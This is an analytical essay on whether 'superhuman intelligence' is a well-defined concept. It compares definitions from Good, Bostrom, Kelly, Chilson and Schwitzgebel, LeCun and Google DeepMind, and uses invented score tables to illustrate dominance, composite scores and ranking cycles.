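# Is "superhuman intelligence" well defined? Comparing people, animals and machines that each win at different tasks

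## What people mean by superhuman intelligence

Superhuman intelligence is intelligence greater than human intelligence. People use the phrase mostly in writing about artificial intelligence (AI), alongside its near-synonym "superintelligence", for machines that would surpass people in intelligence roughly as much as people surpass other animals. Forecasting when such machines might arrive makes sense only if someone could recognise their arrival, but some critics hold that the phrase is meaningless.

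Being better than people at something is apparently not enough to count as a superhuman intelligence. A bat uses echoes to find its way in the dark far better than any person can. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any accountant. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, describes computers as dominating human players since then. Yet hardly anyone would call a bat or a calculator a superhuman intelligence, and most people would at least hesitate to call a chess program one.

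### Good's definition and Bostrom's

Discussions of superhuman intelligence usually start from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers date it to 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To qualify, a machine must beat the best person at each intellectual activity by a wide margin. Good's argument relies on the word "all", because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this argument as the basic case for an "intelligence explosion".

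Irving John Good remarked that the machines of his day had the advantage in speed and accuracy of routine calculation, while people had the advantage in imagination (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularize the word "superintelligence" with his 2014 book of that title. He uses it for any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote this definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they criticize what they call the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked on one scale from less to more intelligent.

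Bostrom's wording of the idea has changed over time in ways that matter. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written before the turn of the century, he required an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field", and he counted wisdom and social skills among those fields as well as creativity in science. In a 2009 piece for Edge, the requirement became "every significant cognitive domain". The 2014 book contains the sentence above, but a later chapter describes intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". "Every" is stricter than "virtually all", which is much stricter than "many". The comparison group also changes, from the best human brains to humans in general and back to the best minds. In a 2019 lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the long-standing AI researcher Wilks points out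 that Bostrom himself concedes that the second 2014 version is vague.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom writes that "many machines and nonhuman animals already perform at superhuman levels in narrow domains", and his examples are bats with sonar, calculators with arithmetic and chess programs with chess. He is more interested in machines with enough general intelligence to replace people across the board. Wilks gives this as the reason for the phrase "many domains", without which the definition would have included machines that have existed for decades. According to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws while people have cleverer brains. But bats use their brains to interpret echoes, so some of the animals' advantages are mental too.

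### Three readings of "superhuman"

In this report, a *task* is a specified problem with a rule for scoring performance on it. Chess becomes a task once someone has fixed the opponents, the time limit and what counts as doing well. An agent's *capability profile* is the list of its scores across many tasks, not combined into a single score. *Narrow superiority* means being better than people at one task or a few related ones, and *general superiority* means being better than people across a broad range of tasks. The *human baseline* is the person or group used for comparison, such as the average adult, the best expert or a large team.

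Writers who call something superhuman may be making any of three claims.

**Better at a named task.** Stafford writes that superhuman intelligence has been a reality in chess for decades. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* counts calculators as a form of "narrow superintelligence", but notes that Bostrom means the general kind. Bostrom accepts the narrower usage if the speaker names the domain, as in "engineering superintelligence". The bat easily counts as superhuman in this sense. But success at the named task may imply nothing about any other task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not make a legal chess move if someone held a chessboard up to its camera, and that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

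**Better at virtually all tasks.** Good's definition and most of Bostrom's belong here. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mainly at Google DeepMind, reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. It explicitly excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The extreme case is *dominance*, in which one agent scores at least as well as another on every task and better on at least one.

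**Higher on one overall score.** This claim is about a total or average score, so an agent can be ahead overall while trailing on many individual tasks. Bostrom slips into this usage when he discusses the future of AI. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel single out, he puts the best AI of 2014 "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", then imagines a system reaching approximate parity with that baseline, later with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and eventually vastly exceeding that. These successive levels suggest a single quantity. Measuring it would require a *composite score*, one number made by weighting and adding scores on many tasks.

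These meanings give different answers when a system is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and people switch between them without noticing. For example, the forum post *Is Superintelligence Here Already?* starts from the success of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself three board games to a level beyond any human player, and concludes that AI "has already far surpassed our own level of intelligence". To get from three games to an overall level of intelligence, the argument needs further support, perhaps evidence that skill at these games goes with skill at much else, but the passage provides none.

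Bostrom may make the same slide. By Wilks's account, he imagines extending Watson, the IBM system that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, to hold the contents of the Library of Congress, and calls the result at least weakly superintelligent because it would know much more than any person and think vastly faster. Wilks objects that Watson did not understand the texts it searched. Even if that objection is unfair, an advantage in knowledge and speed falls short of an advantage in virtually all domains of interest. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* goes further, arguing that the lack of a single, consistent concept of intelligence fatally undermines the core argument of Bostrom's book. That seems too hasty as a general rule, because a loosely worded argument can still hold if every step works under the same reading of its terms, though someone has to check that each step does.

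Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence by speed, by collectivity (many lesser minds working together) and by quality. This division is easy to confuse with the readings above, but it classifies the ways a system might come to outperform people and leaves open what outperforming them means. For example, Wilks comments that very fast calculators have been around for decades and no one considers them intelligent, so speed alone cannot be enough. A system would have to be fast at a wide enough range of things, which again raises the question of how wide that range must be.

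### What "well defined" demands

For "superhuman intelligence" to be well defined, a person using the phrase should be able to say which tasks count and which humans are the comparison. Whether something qualifies should also not depend on arbitrary choices.

Throughout the history of AI, people have tended to change the list of tasks that count as tests of intelligence after machines master them. Mastery of chess was once regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect, but people thought less of it once machines achieved it. AI Myths calls this habit "the AI effect" and quotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. If every task is dropped once a machine masters it, no machine can ever count as superhuman, however capable it is. A list can also include too much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel remark that people cannot detect electrical fields in water,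 but few people would want that to matter much in a definition of superhuman intelligence. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" is presumably meant to exclude such abilities. The phrase relies on human interests, which is defensible when asking what could replace or outcompete people, but much less obviously so when ranking minds in general.

The date when machines became better than humans at a task depends on which humans they are compared with, and the possible answers can differ by decades. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) reports a finding by the researcher Katja Grace that chess programs took about fifty years to get from beating the worst human players to beating the best. The gap in Go was shorter but still considerable. In 1997 the best program won a prize for defeating an eleven-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones, and it took until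 2016 for a program to beat the champion Lee Sedol, by four games to one.

Genewein and colleagues define the human baseline more carefully than most. They use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and add that the first such system will already be superhuman on many of those tasks. Their superintelligence has to beat large groups of experts. People become more capable as their tools improve, so this baseline would rise over time, and in the extreme case people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. They therefore fix the baseline by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do it perhaps ten times faster. They also consider an alternative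 test, which a system passes if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set that test aside, partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, when it would still take people to get outputs they find worthwhile from the system.

The choice of 2010 over 2012, or of tens of thousands of experts over five thousand, is arbitrary. Such details matter only if changing them changes the verdict. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that it often would. They imagine a scheme of tasks and weights that gives some system an intelligence of 3.56, and claim that there will always be another scheme, about equally plausible, with a very different result. This is a serious worry, but two schemes can disagree about how far one agent is ahead of another and still agree about which is ahead. A claim of superhuman intelligence would fail if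 two equally reasonable schemes disagreed about the order.

A word can be meaningful without an exact definition. No one can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is "bald", and competent speakers will argue indefinitely about some men. The word is still meaningful because other men are plainly bald or plainly not. The question of what time it is on the sun, a variant of an example of Wittgenstein's, is different. Clock time depends on where the sun stands in the sky, so it doesn't apply on the sun at all, even as a borderline case. Critics who call "superhuman intelligence" meaningless need to show that it fails to apply in the same way. It is much easier to show that the term has borderline cases, as "bald" does, but that doesn't make it meaningless.

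Vagueness also differs from ambiguity. "Superhuman" is ambiguous when a speaker has not said whether it refers to a named task, virtually all tasks or an overall score, and the speaker can resolve this by saying which. Some vagueness usually remains even then, since "virtually all", for example, does not specify how many exceptions are allowed. This matters more when the agents in question are close to the borderline. If every actual machine were a borderline case, "superhuman intelligence" would still have a meaning but would be of very little use.

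### An invented example

The table below gives capability profiles for three agents on four tasks. The scores are invented. The bird is of a kind that hides food and comes back for it later.

| Task (invented scores out of 100) | Person | Food-storing bird | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden food | 40 | 90 | 95 |
| Reading | 90 | 0 | 95 |
| Chess | 50 | 0 | 99 |
| Working in an unfamiliar kitchen | 95 | 20 | 30 |

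A claim about a single task can be checked by reading one row of the table. The bird is superhuman at finding hidden food, and the machine is superhuman at that and at reading and chess. Whether the machine is better at virtually all tasks is harder to say, because it does badly in the kitchen. Whether one failure in four is an acceptable exception depends on what other tasks belong on the list and how much of ordinary life resembles working in a kitchen. The table gives no rule for calculating an overall score, and adding up the scores in each column may not make sense. A 90 for reading and a 90 for finding hidden food are both high marks on their own tests, but they are not necessarily equal amounts of the same thing. The comparison also depends on which person is used as the baseline. The table uses an average adult. If it used a grandmaster instead, the person's chess score would be far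 above 50, while the score for finding hidden food might not change at all.

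## The view that "smarter than humans" has no meaning

Some critics think that no weighted total of the scores in a capability profile could measure intelligence, because there is no single thing for it to measure. If they are right, the claim that some machine is smarter than people is neither true nor false.

The best-known statement of this view is Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, lists five assumptions behind the fear that superhuman AI will soon take over, and answers each with what he calls a heresy. The first heresy is: "Intelligence is not a single dimension, so 'smarter than humans' is a meaningless concept."

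### Kelly's case against the ladder

According to Kelly, most technical people draw intelligence the way Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*, as a line like loudness in decibels, with a small animal near one end and a genius near the other. The line is then easy to extend past the genius. Kelly compares this line to the old belief in a ladder of life, with fish at the bottom, then reptiles, then mammals. He prefers a chart by the biologist David Hillis that shows the history of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the center and every living species on the rim. On this chart, cockroaches and bacteria are exactly as evolved as people. Kelly concludes that there is no ladder of evolution and "likewise, there is no ladder of intelligence".

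The comparison with evolution does little to support his argument. Cheetahs and sloths have been evolving for the same length of time, yet cheetahs run faster, so equal time spent evolving doesn't show whether one species is better than another at something.

Kelly's challenge about animals is more persuasive. If intelligence had one dimension, someone should be able to rank eight animals he names, including a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. He says no scientific evidence supports any such ranking, and he considers two explanations for the lack of evidence. One is that animals don't differ in intelligence, but zoologists have found remarkable differences in how they think. The other is that they all have the same "general intelligence", which he admits is possible, though nobody has a single measure that could confirm it. The New Atlantis, a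 journal about technology and society, endorses the argument and compares three animals. Dogs respond to human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees can't, but dogs can't use tools as crows do. The journal concludes that asking which of the three is most intelligent is "not really a meaningful question".

Kelly's best-known example is the squirrel, which he says can remember the exact locations of several thousand acorns for years, far more than any person could. He cites no study for this, but his argument doesn't depend on the number. He only needs some animal to beat people at some mental task, and Bostrom already grants that bats do. Kelly adds that the squirrel's memory comes with other abilities that are "dim compared to ours". So he is willing to compare squirrels with people one ability at a time, and objects only to comparing all their abilities together.

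Kelly treats machines the same way. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and a search engine has a larger memory than ours, but he thinks "different" describes them better than "smarter". Early aircraft designers were inspired by flapping wings but ended up with propellers bolted to fixed wings, a kind of flight no animal uses. He expects AI to produce similarly alien kinds of thinking, which he would call "extra-human". He also points out that nobody has a measure that could settle whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, and he expects the same problem in deciding which of two minds is smarter.

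The view still has defenders. Togelius writes in *Complementary Intelligence* (2026) that talking about intelligence as a single dimension, and about whether humans or machines have more of it, is "actively harmful" for understanding either. The philosopher Tim Crane explains why he finds the idea of intelligence problematic in an interview with Arnold, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026).

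### Why composite scores have rivals

Chilson and Schwitzgebel defend Kelly's premise much more carefully than he does. They describe "human-level intelligence" as a vague standard that shifts as people drop tasks from the list once machines master them. They also call it arguably unprincipled, because it favors what our own species is good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, despite being bad at spelling, and nobody proposes them as the standard. People learn language easily, but they struggle with abstract logic, can hold very little in working memory and forget quickly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that leaving a language model's server in the desert without power and then calling it unintelligent is about as fair as a dolphin blaming us for how badly we manage in the sea.

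The charge of vagueness matters most here because it counts against every possible composite score. To build a score, someone has to divide cognition into types of task, weight each type, measure how well a system does at each and combine the results into one number. The formula might include a penalty that gives a low score to any system hopeless at something important, however well it does elsewhere. Every step involves choices, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every scheme has an equally plausible rival.

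The invented scores for the person, the bird and the machine show how this happens. If a model takes a plain average of the four tasks, the machine gets 80 and the person 69. Another model might count only each agent's worst score, on the theory that a mind is only as dependable as its weakest ability. The person then wins by 40 to 30, because the machine does so badly in the kitchen. Neither model is silly, but the machine counts as superhuman only under the first.

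The bird, however, comes last under both models. If the other three tasks are weighted equally, finding hidden food would have to count for about 59% of the total for a weighted average to put the bird ahead of the person. Anyone who proposed that weighting would need to explain why finding hidden food matters more than reading, chess and coping in a kitchen put together. The freedom to choose a model therefore makes some rankings arbitrary but has little effect on others.

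Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to accept at least one ranking of whole capability profiles that doesn't require prior agreement on weights. They write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also propose that intelligence is more general the broader the range of goals and environments in which it succeeds. Together these claims imply that people have more general intelligence than a chess program by almost any plausible measure.

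The choice of weights would be less arbitrary if scientists found one underlying capacity that drives performance across many domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but they see no clear reason to group that ability with solving verbal puzzles. Yet a definition of general intelligence that excluded vision would, they argue, omit a huge part of what most minds do. They don't think IQ scores settle the question either. The scores may correlate with a broader set of abilities in people, but language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this makes the models generally intelligent.

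### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between *familiar* and *strange* intelligence. A system's intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours, either outwardly in behavior or inwardly in mental processes. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses in most respects, and AI is stranger than either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to mix brilliant insights with errors that few people would make.

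Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image recognition as an example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but a program that normally recognizes such objects gets it wrong. Some critics take this as proof that the program never understood the image. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the interpretation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that these programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

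They infer that one ridiculous error doesn't show that a system is far below human level, and that a high score on one test doesn't show that the system is above human level. This seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust overall verdicts based on a few tasks. But it gives no reason to think that results from thousands of varied tasks would be equally uninformative.

### Are people general or specialized?

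Kelly's second heresy is that people don't have general-purpose minds. He thinks the human mind evolved to help one species survive on one planet and sits in a corner of the space of possible minds. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, argued publicly about this claim with Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind.

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports LeCun's claim, made on a podcast, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He said the phrase is meant to describe human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized, and our belief that we are general is "simply an illusion". As evidence, he said "we suck" at chess, because choosing a good move means searching through a huge tree of possible continuations and we don't have the memory for it.

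Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) explains universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Such a system could in theory learn anything computable, and he considers both brains and today's large AI models to be approximately of this kind. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

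The Goldfeder paper, which LeCun co-wrote, appeared in February 2026. It denies confusing the two ideas and argues that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which the paper doesn't consider obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. According to the paper, we feel general "because we can't perceive our blind spots, not because we lack them".

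Neither side's standard is very useful for comparing minds. An old laptop could also run any computation given unlimited time and memory, so generality in Hassabis's sense doesn't distinguish a person from a laptop, unless he can say more about how each learns. The standard in the reply is too demanding. Most of the functions that people can't represent are lists of inputs and outputs with no pattern, and being unable to learn those is no disadvantage. The reply later excludes useless tasks from its own proposal, apparently for this reason.

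Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish two things people might mean by calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and using abstract ideas. They reply that these are the skills our survival depended on, and that an ordinary adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialize in anything they choose, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. In response, they ask whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is "actually any good at chess". He clearly isn't compared with the best computers, and they point out that a program much stronger than Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult to write.

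The Carlsen example doesn't support the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, though it may be a good argument against calling people general. Whether a player is "good" depends on who else is being compared, just as a tall jockey may be a short basketball player, but whether a program plays better than Carlsen does not. Chess can expose a human limitation only if "superhuman at chess" has a meaning. Even if people are specialists, a machine might surpass them at everything they specialize in.

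### Do many dimensions rule out comparison?

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that his first heresy contains two claims. The first is that intelligence has several dimensions. The blogger takes no position on this for people and considers it an open question for machines. The second is that if intelligence has several dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless, which the blogger bluntly calls incorrect.

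Kelly needs an extra premise to get from the first claim to the second, such as that nobody can rank things that vary in several ways. That premise is false, because rectangles vary in length and width but can be ranked by area. A floor of 3 by 8 meters is longer and narrower than one of 5 by 5 meters, but the second is larger, at 25 square meters against 24. Multiplying length by width answers a definite question, such as how much carpet to buy, so the ranking isn't arbitrary.

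Kelly could reply that intelligence is different because no agreed rule combines its dimensions, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue. His premise would then be that nobody can rank things that vary in several ways without an agreed rule for combining them. That premise is more plausible, but it is also false. Doctors have no agreed formula for weighing poor eyesight against weak lungs or a painful knee, and there may be no answer as to whether a patient with asthma is healthier than one with arthritis. But a woman who has recovered from pneumonia and is otherwise unchanged is healthier than she was when she had it. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering *partial* because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Kelly's eight animals may show that intelligence has no complete ordering, but they don't show that it has no ordering at all, which he would need in order to call every claim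 of "smarter" meaningless.

The CITP post gives a similar example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit both accurately and with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than the blogger at all of these, and is therefore a better center fielder however the skills are weighted. This is called dominance, and in the invented table the machine dominates the bird, since it scores higher on all four tasks. No weighting or other formula can reverse that, provided that it never lowers an agent's score for doing better at something.

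A reader commenting under the post fairly objects that we know the component skills of playing center field but may not understand intelligence as well. Baseball's rules limit which skills are relevant, while intelligence has no such rules. If we lengthen the list of tasks enough, it will probably include one at which the weaker agent wins, and then neither agent dominates the other. For example, a human would not dominate a bat if the list included echolocation.

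So Kelly could instead say that the phrase has a meaning but almost never applies. I. J. Good's machine, which surpasses people at all intellectual activities, would be conceivable in the same way as an athlete who holds every world record. This position is better than the one in Kelly's essay, but it depends on how many of those activities machines will eventually do better than people, which conceptual arguments can't settle. The Princeton blogger expects machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions, after a long period in which each side is better at some things. During that period, "machines are smarter than people" would be neither clearly true nor clearly false unless the speaker specified what they meant.

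AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that intelligence has many facets but still defends a threshold. It defines AGI as the point at which we can no longer identify any way in which AI is less capable than people. The exact date may be hard to pin down, but so is the day when a human child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee, and the article maintains that that day does come. The definition avoids the problem of how to weight different abilities, because a system that isn't behind on anything doesn't need its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. But it depends on how hard people look, since a weakness might go unnoticed because nobody had thought of the right test.

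### Order, amounts and limits

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects to an assumption behind the single scale, that intelligence comes in amounts. It criticizes a statement by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. It also criticizes former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's comparison of successive models to a preschooler, an elementary school pupil and a smart high schooler. Both claims require a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and nobody has shown that such a scale exists.

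This is a strong objection to saying that a machine is twice as intelligent as a person, or to plotting intelligence against time. It is a weaker objection to saying that the machine is more intelligent. Geologists rank minerals by which can scratch which, so diamond ranks above quartz and quartz above chalk. They can say that diamond is harder than quartz even though the ranking doesn't show how much harder.

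François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, raises a different objection. In posts quoted by Noahpinion, he calls it a misconception to see intelligence as an unbounded quantity, like height. He defines it as the efficiency with which a mind turns information into skill, and says this efficiency has an upper limit. He compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, because further gains eventually become marginal. If he is right, the best possible mind may not be enormously more intelligent than the best human one. But "smarter than humans" would still have a meaning, since one ball can be rounder than another.

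### What the critics still take for granted

Kelly himself predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". To disagree with him, someone would have to think that one entity will do everything we do better, and both sides would understand what that meant. He uses the same standard when he explains that people don't call Google a superhuman AI, despite its memory, because we can do many things better than it can.

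He could reply that doing everything better is just a long list of claims about single abilities, and that he objects only to the word "smarter", which suggests one scale. That reply would be consistent, but it would mean that only the overall-score reading of "superhuman" lacks meaning. The reading closest to Good's definition would make sense, though he thinks it is false. He thinks so because of an engineer's rule that nothing can be the best at everything, since improving one feature makes another worse. The rule may well hold for designs built with the same resources, but it doesn't obviously hold between a brain that runs on about twenty watts and a data center that uses millions of times as much power.

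Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, yet they use its terms to make a forecast. Borrowing a word from the philosopher Susan Schneider, they call an uneven "hyperintelligence", far beyond us in some ways and behind us in others, "a much likelier outcome than a general superintelligence" that outperforms us at virtually all intellectual tasks. This comparison makes sense only if "general superintelligence" has a meaning. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as our architecture differs from AI's. This needs more support, because a calculator's architecture is also very different from a brain's, and people have kept no advantage over it in multiplication. Different designs make an uneven profile likely at first, but whether people keep any lead also depends on how hard developers work on the machines' weak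 points.

LeCun has disliked the word "general" for some time. Columbia Engineering reported that in an earlier talk about how AI might match and exceed human-level intelligence, he said of the term AGI, "I hate that term", and suggested "Advanced Machine Intelligence" instead. In their paper, he, Goldfeder and colleagues propose another replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which they define as intelligence "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of adapting to useful tasks that humans can't do. So they reject "general" but keep "superhuman". Their target is in one respect more demanding than Bostrom's, since it covers any human task rather than virtually all of them, though the system only has to be able to learn each task, not be good at it from the start.

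They propose to measure progress toward this target by how quickly an agent acquires new skills, which they consider more practical than testing an endless list of abilities. But one agent might learn board games in an hour and take years to learn how to comfort a child, while another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, someone would have to decide which skills to include and how much each counts. The proposal includes only new tasks with "utility", but it leaves the definition of utility to others.

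## The view that superhuman means better at virtually everything people do

Kelly's prediction that no single machine will do everything better than people makes sense without a scale of intelligence. Someone could test it by comparing a machine with people one task at a time until the machine lost or the tasks ran out, without ever adding a chess score to a reading score. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, most of Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence, and more recent definitions from Google DeepMind work the same way.

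### Dominance

If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the scores of agents A and B on task *i*, then A dominates B when *aᵢ* ≥ *bᵢ* for every task and *aᵢ* > *bᵢ* for at least one. The definition only compares scores on the same task, so marking the reading test out of a thousand instead of a hundred would not change whether A dominates B.

If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A also dominates C, because A does at least as well as B on every task and B does at least as well as C. Dominance therefore can't form a cycle, but it is only a partial order, because it doesn't rank two agents when each is better than the other at some task.

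In the invented table of a person, a bird and a machine, the machine dominates the bird, and no other pair can be ranked. The person beats the machine only in the kitchen, and the bird beats the person only at finding food, but one win is enough to prevent dominance.

Adding a task can end one agent's dominance over another, but once each agent has won a task, adding more can't make either one dominant. If a coin toss decided the winner of each task, one of the two agents would dominate the other about one time in eight with four tasks, and about once in half a million with twenty.

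### From "every task" to "virtually all"

Surveys of AI experts use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that outperform people at every task, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions. The simplest way to make his phrase exact is to choose a share of the tasks and count one agent as better than another if it wins on at least that share.

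If an agent must win at least three quarters of the tasks to rank above another, all three agents in the invented table can be ranked. The machine beats the person on three tasks out of four, the person beats the bird on three out of four, and the machine beats the bird on all of them. If the required share is 80%, only the machine and the bird can be ranked against each other.

A low share can also produce contradictory rankings. The next table gives invented scores for three machines.

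| Task (invented scores out of 100) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Proving a theorem | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Planning a journey | 60 | 30 | 90 |

Suppose A beats B at translating and planning, B beats C at translating and proving, and C beats A at proving and planning. If "better" means better on most of these three tasks, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The Marquis de Condorcet found the same pattern in elections in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of tasks.

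No circle of three can arise if the required share is more than two thirds. In such a circle, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A, each on more than two thirds of the tasks. Each would fail on fewer than a third, so the three sets of failures together would cover less than the whole list, even if they didn't overlap. At least one task would remain on which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, which is impossible because A would have to score higher than itself.

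The same argument rules out circles of four agents if the share is more than three quarters, and of five if it is more than four fifths. At 90%, a circle would need at least ten agents. But unlike dominance, even a high share doesn't guarantee that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C. If A beats B on 90% of tasks and B beats C on 90%, A may beat C on as few as 80%, which is below the 90% needed to count as better.

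Counting tasks also leaves out how much each side wins by. Suppose a machine scores 51 to a person's 50 on nine tasks, and 0 to the person's 100 on the tenth. It wins on 90% of the tasks, though most people would rather have the person's abilities. The count also depends on how someone divides up the tasks. If a machine beats a person at three tasks out of four, including chess, then splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames would raise its wins to five out of six, which passes the 80% test. Counting each task once is therefore a kind of weighting, even though it doesn't require scores on different tasks to share a unit.

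### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates the depth of a system's abilities from their breadth. Depth is how well the system does a task compared with people, and breadth is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given depth. The paper divides depth into the levels below, and breadth into "narrow" and "general".

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples from the paper |
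|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish |

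From "Competent" upward, systems are compared only with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does much better on a few. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated chatbots such as ChatGPT "Emerging" overall but considered them "Competent" at short essays and simple coding. A system that is "Superhuman" over a wide range of tasks counts as artificial superintelligence (ASI).

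Rating systems against people instead of each other prevents circles. If the median person scored 50 on each task in the table with the circle, A, B and C would each beat that person on two of the three tasks, so a rule that required two thirds of the tasks would give all three the same rating. But a rating hides differences between profiles, so Morris and colleagues suggest that developers also publish the mixture of levels behind it.

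"Levels of AGI" leaves open which tasks a system should be tested on and what share it must pass. It suggests that the share would be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people are uneven too and still count as generally intelligent. It also proposes that testers keep adding tasks. A task that people can typically do and the system can't is evidence against the system's rating, but eventually any failures that testers haven't found would be too specialized or unusual to matter in practice.

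*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five degrees of generality instead. Finer degrees would help describe a system that can do half of what people do, but they wouldn't settle which degree is broad enough for superintelligence.

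"Better than every person" is also ambiguous when there are many tasks. A machine could be second best in the world at ten tasks, with a different person best at each one and mediocre at the other nine. The machine would beat each of these people at nine tasks but wouldn't be the best at any. Morris and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by applying the standard to each task separately, so this machine wouldn't be superhuman at anything. Their choice makes sense if the question is whether people still have something to contribute, because people can call in a specialist.

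### A profile instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, describes how testers might draw up a capability profile. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then report the percentage of the sample that each system beats on each faculty.

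According to the paper, a system below the median on even one of the ten faculties has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations, while a system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. One at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample across the whole range, but Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample includes every human talent. They also mention requiring the system to equal the sample's best score on each faculty, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

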